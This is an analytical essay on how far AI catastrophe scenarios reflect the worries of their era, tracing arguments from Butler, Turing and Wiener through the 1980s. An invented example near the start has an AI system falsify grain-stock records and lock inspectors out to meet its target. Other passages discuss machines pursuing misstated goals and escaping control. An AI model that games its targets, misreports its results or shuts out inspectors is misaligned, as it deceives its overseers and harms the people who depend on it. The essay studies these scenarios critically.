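# How far AI catastrophe scenarios reflect the worries of their own time

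## The claim, and how it can be tested

AI catastrophe scenarios describe how artificial intelligence (AI) could bring disaster on a whole society or the human species. People wrote them long before anyone could build such machines. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) trace the idea to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, followed by warnings from scientists such as Alan Turing in the 1950s. In May 2023, leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

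A common objection to AI catastrophe scenarios is that they mostly restate the worries of their decade. The strong form of this claim is that without those worries, nobody would have thought of the scenario or taken it seriously. The weak form is that the worries only supply the details, and a writer in another decade would have described the same danger with different weapons and villains. If the strong form is true of a scenario, reading it teaches nothing about AI, but if only the weak form is true, a reader can discount the details and still has to deal with the danger.

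James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, comes close to the strong form in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS. Lewis calls nuclear war "the template" for today's fears of technological catastrophe, and traces the theme of uncontrolled science endangering humanity through films made after 1945, including *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*. Lewis also blames a loss of faith in democratic government, and an internet on which frightening stories win the largest audiences. Lewis starts from the position that the fears are false, because earlier panics over famine and overpopulation came to nothing, and asks only why people voice them. Nuclear war is an awkward exception to this argument, because Lewis accepts that it was a real existential threat. The fear that supplied the template was therefore both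 typical of its period and well founded.

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, is closer to the weak form. It criticises the comparison of AI with a nuclear attack for relying on an analogy from the early Cold War, but does not dispute the need for "urgent policy responses" to advances in AI.

### Taking a scenario apart

Testing either form requires a way to separate the details of a scenario from its core. Scholars admit to much confusion over the word "scenario", as Spaniol (2018) documents in *Defining scenario*. According to a review by Hughes, most typologies treat a scenario as a succession of events through time. In this sense, an AI catastrophe scenario describes a course of events that leads from some development in AI to a catastrophe. The scenario as a planning tool dates from the Cold War. Millett, in *Should Probabilities Be Used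 with Scenarios*, credits it to Herman Kahn and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who laid out alternative paths to nuclear war for the US Air Force in the 1950s.

A scenario usually rests on a threat model, a causal claim about what goes wrong, why, and how it does harm. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), for example, examines the "causal pathways" by which AI systems could trigger an existential catastrophe. Within the threat model, the failure mechanism is the reason the AI or its users do harm. Everything else in the scenario is setting, including the actors, weapons, institutions, dates and proposed remedies.

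In one invented scenario, a port authority puts an AI system in charge of a region's grain reserve in 2031 and instructs it to keep the recorded stock above a target. Editing the records is quicker than moving grain, so the system edits the records. Inspections would lower the recorded figure, so it locks the inspectors out. By the time lorry drivers find the silos empty, three countries are a week from running out of bread. Their governments agree to place all such systems under a UN inspectorate.

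| Part | In the grain scenario |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An AI system in charge of an essential supply pursues a badly stated goal, hides the shortfall and so causes a famine |
| Failure mechanism | The system pursues the recorded figure instead of the grain, and blocks whatever would lower that figure |
| Setting | 2031, the port authority, the grain reserve, the three countries, the UN inspectorate |

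An element counts as setting if it can be replaced and the explanation of the machine's behaviour still works. A writer in 1960 could have used an air-defence computer and a readiness score without changing the failure mechanism. The channel of harm, here the food supply, is part of the threat model, but it counts as setting in this split because another channel could have replaced it.

Critch and Russell do something similar with a story called "The Production Web". In the story, companies adopt software that automates their managers, then most of their workers, until a group of fully automated firms trades mainly with itself and uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The analysis that follows has four steps: AI spreads while it is useful; competition pushes institutions to hand over control; people cannot agree on when to slow down; and the closed loop of firms has no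 incentive to protect human well-being. This analysis drops the story's 3D printers and severance packages but keeps the competition between firms. A critic could say that this competition also comes from the period in which the story was written, much as the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that technologists who imagine a ruthless superintelligence are describing capitalism. A period can therefore influence a failure mechanism as well as a setting, as the strong claim requires.

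Present-centred framing means building a scenario about the future from the actors, technologies and worries that are prominent at the time of writing, without a reason to expect them to persist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a version of it in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including Kasirzadeh's, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI disrupts or takes over the systems they depend on. Jedlička objects that these scenarios extend existing trends and take current social attitudes for granted, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Extending a trend is a fault only if the author gives no reason why the trend, or the public's passivity, should last. Why authors use the present to describe a distant future is partly a question for psychology, including construal level theory, which holds that people think about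 distant things in more abstract terms.

### Four explanations of a match

If a scenario resembles the worries of its period, there are at least four possible explanations, and several may hold at once.

If AI catastrophe scenarios are projections, anxiety shapes their content. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a version of this view, that societies which once feared the steam engine and nuclear energy now project a comparable fear of obsolescence onto AI. Individual temperament may also shape the content. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 over fears about AI, attributed his concern to being "mildly depressed".

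Under the evidence explanation, the same new facts justify both the worry and the scenario. Between the world wars, many politicians expected bombers to destroy civilisation. That suited the gloom of the time, but the First World War had also given them good reason to expect ever more destructive weapons. Ben Landau-Taylor is otherwise scornful of such predictions in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He concedes, however, that those who feared the bombing of cities foresaw what form the raids would take, but greatly overestimated their effects.

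Selection means that, of the many scenarios that exist at any moment, the period determines which reach a wide public. Landau-Taylor lists several that never did, such as electromagnetic pulse weapons, accidents at particle accelerators and self-replicating nanotechnology. Speculation about artificial minds supplanting humanity is older than the electronic computer, but according to Landau-Taylor it reached the general public as a serious prospect only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

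The last explanation is incentives, meaning that authors frame a danger to win money or an audience. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some chief executives of warning about AI because regulation would shield them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI, so the same suspicion applies to him.

Each explanation leads to different expectations about a given element of a scenario, say a rogue missile computer or an AI-designed virus.

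| Explanation | Does it appear before the worry? | Does it outlast the worry? | Does it follow new facts? | Does it vary with the audience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | No | No, it fades with the mood | No | No, it varies with the author's own fears |
| Evidence | Only if the facts came first | Yes, while the facts stand | Yes | No |
| Selection | Yes, in little-read work | Yes, in little-read work | Not necessarily | Its popularity does, its content does not |
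| Incentives | Only if the reward came first | Only while it pays | No, it follows the reward | Yes, even for a single author |

Projection and evidence are the hardest pair to separate because public moods and technical facts tend to change at the same time. ChatGPT was new evidence of what AI could do and also the start of wide public alarm. Cases where only one changes are more informative, such as when public anxiety fades but the technical facts stay the same. If a fear lasts for many decades, that also counts against its being a projection of any single decade. A Taipei Times (2023) article on AI in film remarks on "how little has changed in our thinking for close to a century", from fears of human obsolescence to the malevolent machine. If that is right, Cold War anxiety cannot be the source of those elements, though a lasting human anxiety still could be.

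*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto-style text from each of three camps, all published between 2022 and 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned of human extinction, Andreessen of stagnation and regulation, and the Distributed AI Research Institute of harm to marginalised communities. A shared mood can hardly explain why three camps writing in the same few years feared such different things. But the comparison does not show that incentives explain the difference either, because the camps differ in their values and beliefs as well as in their readers. A better test would compare what one author tells funders with what the same author tells the general public.

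### What the origin of a belief can prove

Even clear evidence that a scenario projects the worries of its time would not show that the scenario is false. Treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false is the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. The toy is right half the time, so learning that someone relied on it is no evidence against the answer. A critic can infer from a belief's origin that it is false only if the process that produced it yields false beliefs much more often than true ones, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

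The list of failed panics in the CSIS essay is perhaps best read as an argument that predictions of technological doom are nearly always wrong, so this one probably is too. That form of argument is legitimate, but the sample is weak. Lewis picked the failures, and any list of past predictions of human extinction can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

What an origin can do is remove the justification for a belief. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of such an argument:

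- Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes p.
- Epistemic premise: X does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief in p is unjustified.

Even if the argument succeeds, p may still be true. Kahane also sets a demanding standard for the causal premise, since X must leave no room for any process that tracks the truth. A factor that merely drew someone's attention to a claim they had independent reason to believe does not undermine that belief. Among the four explanations, selection therefore leaves the reasons for a scenario intact, as it would if the Cold War only made an existing scenario famous. But if a funder's wishes dictated the scenario's content, the author's word is no longer a reason to believe it. Debunking can apply to both sides of a dispute, including to confidence that AI is safe.

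An account of a belief's origins can properly defeat one kind of argument, namely that a claim must be true because so many well-placed people believe it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, came near to this argument in 2023. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that the alarm was loudest among AI's own developers and that "We must take those warnings seriously." Such reasoning assumes that expert knowledge best explains the experts' belief. On Klement's analysis, a critic who finds a better explanation in mood or money has a fair rebuttal. That rebuttal does not work against an argument that sets out its reasons in full.

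Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *The Genetic Fallacy*, though he has a stake in the matter because his writing inspired much of the organised concern about extinction from AI. He argues that technical arguments take priority where they exist, and that the sources of an idea deserve attention where clear-cut evidence is missing. Both conditions apply to AI catastrophe, because the technical arguments are detailed and no catastrophe has occurred that could settle them.

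### Matches found in hindsight

Some matches between a scenario and its period are produced by hindsight matching, which means choosing, after the fact, whichever of the period's worries best fits the scenario. Film critics have done this for decades, and Bordwell (2014) gives several examples in *Zip, zero, Zeitgeist*. One critic saw a longing for Barack Obama in two films of 2008, *WALL-E* and *Milk*, but *Milk* began as a project in 1992, and the makers of *WALL-E* first discussed it in 1994. Bordwell also lists ten films from 1956, including *The Ten Commandments*, *The Searchers* and *Guys and Dolls*, and points out that a critic who picks just one can attribute almost any state of mind to the American public.

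A scenario can easily match one of its decade's worries by chance. Suppose a decade has ten prominent worries, each with a one-in-five chance of loosely fitting a given scenario by accident. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one fits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, so a loose match is almost no evidence that the scenario reflects the worries of its time.

The safeguard is to list a period's worries from other sources before reading its scenarios, choose the scenarios by a fixed rule, and count those that do not fit the list. If the list came from the scenarios themselves, the reasoning would be circular in the way Bordwell describes, where films are taken to reveal what society feels and are also used as the proof that society feels it.

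### Experts, fiction and the press

Expert threat models, fiction and press coverage are shaped by different pressures, so a finding about one does not carry over to the others. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) presents its threat model partly as fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of events and conditions that could lead to disaster. A reader can dispute a single branch and see what depends on it. Fiction offers no such breakdown, and its content often comes from sources other than anxiety or evidence. Bordwell shows that *Dawn of the Planet of the Apes*, which one columnist read as an allegory of conflict in the Middle East, follows the plot of a revisionist Western combined with a family adventure. A writer may likewise include a murderous robot because the plot needs a villain.

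Press coverage measures attention, so it can show when the public noticed a scenario. That makes it useful for studying selection, but it is a poor guide to when the idea arose or how good the reasons for it were. Qualifications also get lost between experts and the public, as Landau-Taylor describes in Palladium. "AI 2027", a widely read scenario from 2025, had to add a note explaining that 2027 was only its single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Its title alone is therefore a poor basis for testing its forecast.

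The CSIS essay does not separate these categories. It criticises public statements by "people who should know better", but its evidence for the nuclear template is a list of films, and Lewis does not show that the films shaped those statements. They may have, since experts watch films too. Some documents also belong to more than one category. Critch and Russell's paper contains both openly fictional stories and causal analysis, so it makes sense to judge "The Production Web" as a story and its four steps as a threat model.

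## Nuclear war and automation, up to 1969

Machine takeover is a much older idea than nuclear war. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals, that people already spent their working lives tending them, and that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He recommended destroying every machine immediately. The narrator of George Eliot's 1879 essay "Shadows of the Coming Race" imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves and displace humanity without ever becoming conscious. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", factory-made workers rebel and kill almost everyone.

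The idea that machines might replace humanity therefore cannot have come from fear of the bomb. These works fit their own times. Butler wrote four years after *On the Origin of Species* and put Darwin's name in his title. Čapek wrote three years after the Russian Revolution, though that match is looser, and a critic could easily have found it in hindsight. Butler's and Eliot's machines win by evolution and Čapek's robots win by revolt, so in none of the three works does the trouble come from a machine that does exactly what it was told to do. The argument about literal obedience, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener made in 1960, has a different origin, so the early dates of these works do not settle whether it needed the Cold War.

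### Turing's talks of 1951

Butler's idea passed directly into early computing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued from the design of a learning machine. A schoolmaster would train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and it would choose its actions by looking up how similar choices had turned out. Turing expected that once this method worked, machines would soon overtake "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", citing Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) for this outcome.

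Turing mentions no weapon or war in the talk, although the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and the Korean War was under way. The only social worry he raises is that intellectuals would fear for their jobs. He thought they were mistaken, because trying to keep up with the machines would give them plenty to do. His account of how catastrophe would happen is thin, because he explains why machines would be able to take control but not why they would do so.

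Turing gave a similar warning on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, in *Can digital computers think?*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which he considers turning off the power "at strategic moments" and expects that humans would still "feel greatly humbled" as a species. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes his relaxed timetable, in which such machines, if they came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

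Few people heard this. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) puts the usual audience for a talk on that station at around 90,000. Turing was one of five computing pioneers in the series, and the others mostly reassured listeners that nobody was building an "electronic brain". Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, reassured them that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Wiener came to see this literalness as a danger.

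### Wiener's war game

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The field grew out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns, as Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. Many of Wiener's early public warnings were about work. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he expected "an abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive factory labour. In a newspaper report that the website Afflictor reprints, he estimated that robot factories would take 10 or 20 years to arrive, or less if the United States went to war with Russia, so the Cold War affected only the timing in his forecast.

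Wiener also worried about control, though not consistently. In a 1949 essay that Vice quotes, he warned that any independence people give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". In a calmer 1952 paper, he saw the danger in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Arthur Samuel, an engineer who had worked at IBM, looked back on that paper in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981). According to Samuel, Wiener was complacent in 1952 partly because he believed computers would always be far more limited than brains, and Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

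By 1960, the superpowers had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, and Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he did. Either development could explain Wiener's alarm, so the steps of his argument are a better guide to what worried him than its timing.

Wiener adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) from a lecture to American scientists. One newspaper headlined the lecture "Machines That Think Held Evil", in a clipping reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. The simplest game-playing machines gave numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of their pieces, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stopped from time to time to work out which weights best matched the games that players had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it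 could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines had already escaped "the completely effective control" of their makers.

Speed makes this worse because a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to prevent anything. Wiener compares people in this position to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

Wiener then applied the argument to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first, and because military technology was changing too fast. If the rules for winning the game differed from the country's actual aims, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival for "a nominal victory on points".

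The same thing can happen in a bottle factory. If the owner programs it for maximum productivity, it may fill the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. In all such cases, Wiener argues, the goal people give a machine must be "the purpose which we really desire".

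The failure occurs when a machine pursues the goal someone stated instead of the one they meant, and nobody corrects it in time. The missiles and the war game are only the setting, because the factory owner suffers the same failure without them. The idea is also older than the Cold War. W. W. Jacobs published "The Monkey's Paw" in 1902, and the genie tale in the *Arabian Nights*, which Wiener also cites, is centuries older.

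The article uses nuclear war both to raise the alarm and to explain why the machine has to learn from a game. A bottle maker who sets the wrong target can lose money and set a better one next year, but nobody can correct a nuclear command system by trial and error. Another hazard could replace nuclear war in this step of the argument only if its first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it.

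Wiener also had good reason to choose a military setting. According to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of US federal research funding in the 1950s. IBM earned more in that decade from custom military systems, such as the hardware for the SAGE air-defence network, than from its standard computers. Wiener believed that simpler automatic devices, which did not learn, were probably already in use for push-button war. In 1960, air defence and missiles were the most obvious places where a fast computer might do irreversible damage. This suggests that Wiener was responding to evidence more than projecting his fears, although fear of missiles may also have made him readier to see danger in a game of checkers.

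### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what someone has put in. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

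Samuel's argument that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to rebel like Čapek's robots. It does not answer the bottle factory example, in which the machine also follows its owner's instruction, but the instruction is wrong. Samuel allowed that a machine could derive intentions from those of its programmer, and a machine that gives up a country to win on points has derived its plan this way.

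*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported a second argument from Samuel. People must understand intelligence better before they can teach it to a machine, he argued, so their control will grow along with the machine's ability. Samuel conceded that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, but he put the chance of anyone building one at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Wiener had already answered the point about control in 1960, arguing that people may in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but too late. Modern neural networks also count against Samuel's argument, because they learn from data in ways their builders only partly understand.

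Nuclear weapons play no part in either disagreement. Other writers of the time made points close to Wiener's about ordinary decisions. Burck describes an article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who worried that a computer might plot the route of a new highway from physical measurements alone and ignore the ugliness it would cause. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that computers are single-minded, while people have many motives at once. A human decision-maker is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, but a computer can deal only with what its programmer foresaw. Neisser thought this mattered little in technical work but a great deal in social, economic, military and government decisions.

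Burck replied that such critics assumed people would take the worst possible course. He argued that competition would punish any company that left its judgment to a machine. Critch and Russell's story of the automated firms rests on the opposite assumption, that competition rewards companies that hand over control.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Turing had expected machines to overtake people quickly without explaining in any detail why. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason. His argument, in a passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, runs as follows:

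1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the first machine of this kind would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The danger is that a machine might not meet this condition, though the passage doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that it would take its instructions literally, like Wiener's machine. The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because an explosion requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Good asserts without argument that this would "unquestionably"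 happen.

A critic could easily tie this argument to the Cold War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces a note in which Good traces the paper to talks he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and January 1963. Good also thanks a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon.

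But Good had already described the intelligence explosion in a 1959 lecture at IBM, where he said it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the missile crisis of 1962 cannot have given him the idea. A more general Cold War anxiety may lie behind his paper's opening sentence, but in that sentence the machine saves humanity. The argument itself involves no weapons, enemy or war, so it does not depend on the existence of nuclear weapons.

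### The automation scare

Much of the public alarm about computers in these years concerned jobs. In October 1964, Burck listed three main fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to push people into a humiliating and inferior role, and that people would leave important moral and social decisions to them. Burck mentioned only later, as a further worry, that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge. The list comes from one business magazine, but Burck wrote it just two years after the missile crisis, so hindsight did not shape it.

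AI researchers helped to start the automation scare. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had built one of the first theorem-proving programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music. They added that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. As Garvey (2018) recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, the mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that they had a duty to alert society's intellectual leaders to developments only a decade away. Simon went further in 1960, writing that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every organisational function, and that more of the workforce would become "mahouts and wheelbarrow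 pushers".

The prospect of funding may have encouraged such statements. Garvey argues that the predictions helped to win large grants from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department had set up in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. If so, Cold War military funding contributed to the automation scare by rewarding optimism about computers. Kelly, in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the researchers more credit for sincerity. In Kelly's account, Simon and his colleagues were convinced that the public misunderstood their work, and speculated about its effects on society to correct the misunderstanding.

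The US Bureau of Labor Statistics listed more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963 on the implications of automation and other new technology. The count indicates how much attention the subject received, without distinguishing fearful writers from the rest. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on the subject. Its 34 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. According to the journal Modern Age, more than 500 newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum within a year. Later in 1964 Johnson launched a national commission on technology and automation.

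The three revolutions were in "cybernation" (computers combined with automatic machinery), weaponry and human rights. The signers worried about both computers and nuclear weapons but treated them as separate problems. Their worry about computers was also quite different from Wiener's, because a machine that takes a worker's job causes harm by doing exactly what its owner wants.

Sceptics pointed to how slowly firms were adopting the technology. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books with Donald Michael, who had written the report *Cybernation* (1962), one sceptic cited a Labor Department study of 36 industries. The study mentioned no likely use for computers in 16 of the industries, and only office uses in another six. Robots spread slowly too. *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), in The American Interest, describes how Unimate, an industrial robot, poured a beer on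 *The Tonight Show* and then found few buyers, because labour was plentiful and manufacturers distrusted an expensive, unproven machine.

By the late 1960s the automation scare was fading. Garvey attributes this to researchers' failure to deliver what they had promised. Simon still stood by his chess forecast in 1964, but no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, so the scare did not fade in response to a reduced nuclear danger. Its decline fits the evidence explanation better, because the fear grew with claims about what computers could soon do and shrank when those claims failed.

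Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine that outperforms every human, so it became less urgent when Simon's deadline passed. The missed deadline did less damage to Wiener's bottle factory example, which needs only a machine that follows a bad instruction for six months without anyone checking its output.

### Takeover without the missiles

Some fiction combined computers with nuclear weapons. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, and the two use the missiles to force humanity to obey them. The machines' power over people comes from the missiles, so the story would be hard to move to a setting without them. But in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew by much simpler means.

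Wiener's argument depends less on missiles than Jones's plot does. It also applies to Johnson and Kobler's highway planner, which ruins a landscape because nobody included the landscape in the calculation. The harm is smaller there, since an ugly road is not a catastrophe. To make a literal-minded machine dangerous to a whole nation, a writer has to put it in charge of something very powerful, and in 1960 the nuclear arsenal was the obvious choice. Nuclear weapons therefore explain why Wiener's best-known example is so severe, but the machine goes wrong for the same reason in the missile, road and bottle examples.

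Turing and Good gave a different reason why humans might lose control, which was that machines could become more intelligent than people. Neither relied on nuclear weapons in his argument. The Cold War may still have won Wiener a larger audience, because readers in 1960 already feared a war that could start at the push of a button. Later writers restated his argument without nuclear weapons.

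## Economic rivalry and missile defence, 1970 to 1999

In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months and soon have "incalculable" powers. Darrach attributed the forecast to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who denied having made it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found several other errors in the article, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. The article shows what a mass magazine would print in 1970, but it is poor evidence of what researchers believed.

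A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI is a better guide. Michie (1973) reports the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. About 27 per cent expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected one in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take longer. The median answer was 50 years, compared with 30 to 40 in most later surveys, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, though the 1972 form offered so few options that some respondents may have rounded up.

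The poll also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie does not say how many answered, or what they understood by a takeover. Still, neither public alarm nor excitement about rapid progress can easily explain why many of these researchers took the risk seriously. The automation scare had faded, ARPA was cutting its AI budget, and most of them thought human-level machines were decades away.

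### What experts feared in 1973

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) reprinted the poll's forecasts in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* and added their own study. They considered machines "still remote" from the complexity of human thought, but expected computers to gain influence over people's lives long before that changed, so they asked about particular products.

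Firschein and colleagues first divided AI into areas and imagined the products that progress in each might bring. They then ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would go on sale. They also judged whether its applications and social effects were possible, and whether they were desirable.

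This design separates whether something can happen from whether it would be bad, which *Life* had not done. Its weakness is that experts could judge only products that someone had already imagined by 1973, and a panel is unlikely to notice a missing product even if it can correct a wrong date.

Michie gives more detail on one danger, discussed by a working party that the Rockefeller Foundation brought together in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como. Its members expected cities to join up the computers that ran their telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals. These networks might later become able to plan and make decisions, using methods developed for robots in space and under the sea. City dwellers could then come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. The working party suggested auditing computer programs and writing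 other programs to explain them.

The single computer network that runs a whole city now looks like a product of the early 1970s, when urban data systems were a subject of their own. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), a commentary on the conference where Firschein and colleagues presented their study, cites eight works, two of them on such systems. But it also cites "The Machine Stops", a 1909 story by E. M. Forster that it credits to H. G. Wells. In the story, people depend for everything on a machine that no one understands as a whole, and they die when it breaks down. The working party was therefore worried about a kind of failure that Forster had described more than sixty years earlier, and only the city setting was new.

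### Weizenbaum and the war in Vietnam

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried less about what machines might do by themselves than about what people would let them decide. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum was alarmed that people confided in a program that understood nothing, and that some psychiatrists proposed automating therapy along similar lines.

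Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes between deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes judgement. People acquire judgement by living a human life, with a body, a childhood and other people around them. A computer has no such history, so Weizenbaum thought it should not be given certain tasks even if it could perform them. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum calls some applications "simply obscene". His example was a proposal to connect an animal's brain and visual system to a computer, which he considered "an attack on life itself". He also warned against applications with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee.

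Several of Weizenbaum's examples came from the Vietnam War. Officers used computers to help choose which hamlets to bomb and which areas to declare free-fire zones, without knowing how the machines reached their results. When the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, the Pentagon's computers turned genuine strike reports into false ones, which went to government leaders. The country's most senior military officer later complained that he had become a slave to computers. Weizenbaum took the remark as a sign of how easily people could use a machine to disown their decisions.

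In the Cambodian case, officers chose targets using computer results they could not check. A critic could fairly object that officials decided to lie and the computer only processed the records, but this applies to the deception and not to the choice of targets. Weizenbaum argued that large programs, patched over the years by many programmers, often become incomprehensible even to the people who maintain them. His argument resembles Wiener's worry about slow human understanding, but it applies even to machines that cannot learn or outsmart anyone.

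Some of Weizenbaum's examples came from the war and involved deaths, but his argument began with ELIZA. Because the military examples described things that had already happened, they are evidence for his claim more than projections of a national mood. The argument also works without the war. Rosenberg applied it twelve years later to expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. He feared that bureaucrats would defend their decisions by appealing to an infallible computer, and that one program's version of a subject would become "the equivalent of a state religion". Boden (1977), in *Social implications of intelligent machines*, saw a related danger in cheap microelectronics, which would spread intelligent machines and so threaten people's concept of themselves.

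### Japan's Fifth Generation

The funding cuts of the 1970s hit AI hard because its goals were distant and its machines were expensive. Grudin writes in *AI and HCI* that AI had to compete for resources with research on human–computer interaction, which aimed at quicker improvements to ordinary computers. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec as recalling that researchers who had fallen short of their promises felt unable to promise ARPA less in their next proposal, "so they promised more". ARPA eventually cut some contracts to almost nothing.

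Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Herbert Simon, hoped to revive AI research with expert systems. In the late 1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began to plan a national computing project partly inspired by his work, and consulted him about it. The ministry announced the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. In an invited speech there, Feigenbaum praised the project's prospects and called for more international collaboration. He then returned home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat the project posed.

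With the writer Pamela McCorduck, Feigenbaum set out the warning in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). Their argument, as Garvey summarises it, runs as follows:

1. Information and knowledge are replacing material resources as the source of national wealth.
2. Japan has few natural resources, so it must dominate the computer industry and build a "knowledge industry".
3. Its AI project is therefore an attempt to become the world's dominant industrial power.
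4. Unless the United States responds with a large project of its own, it will become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

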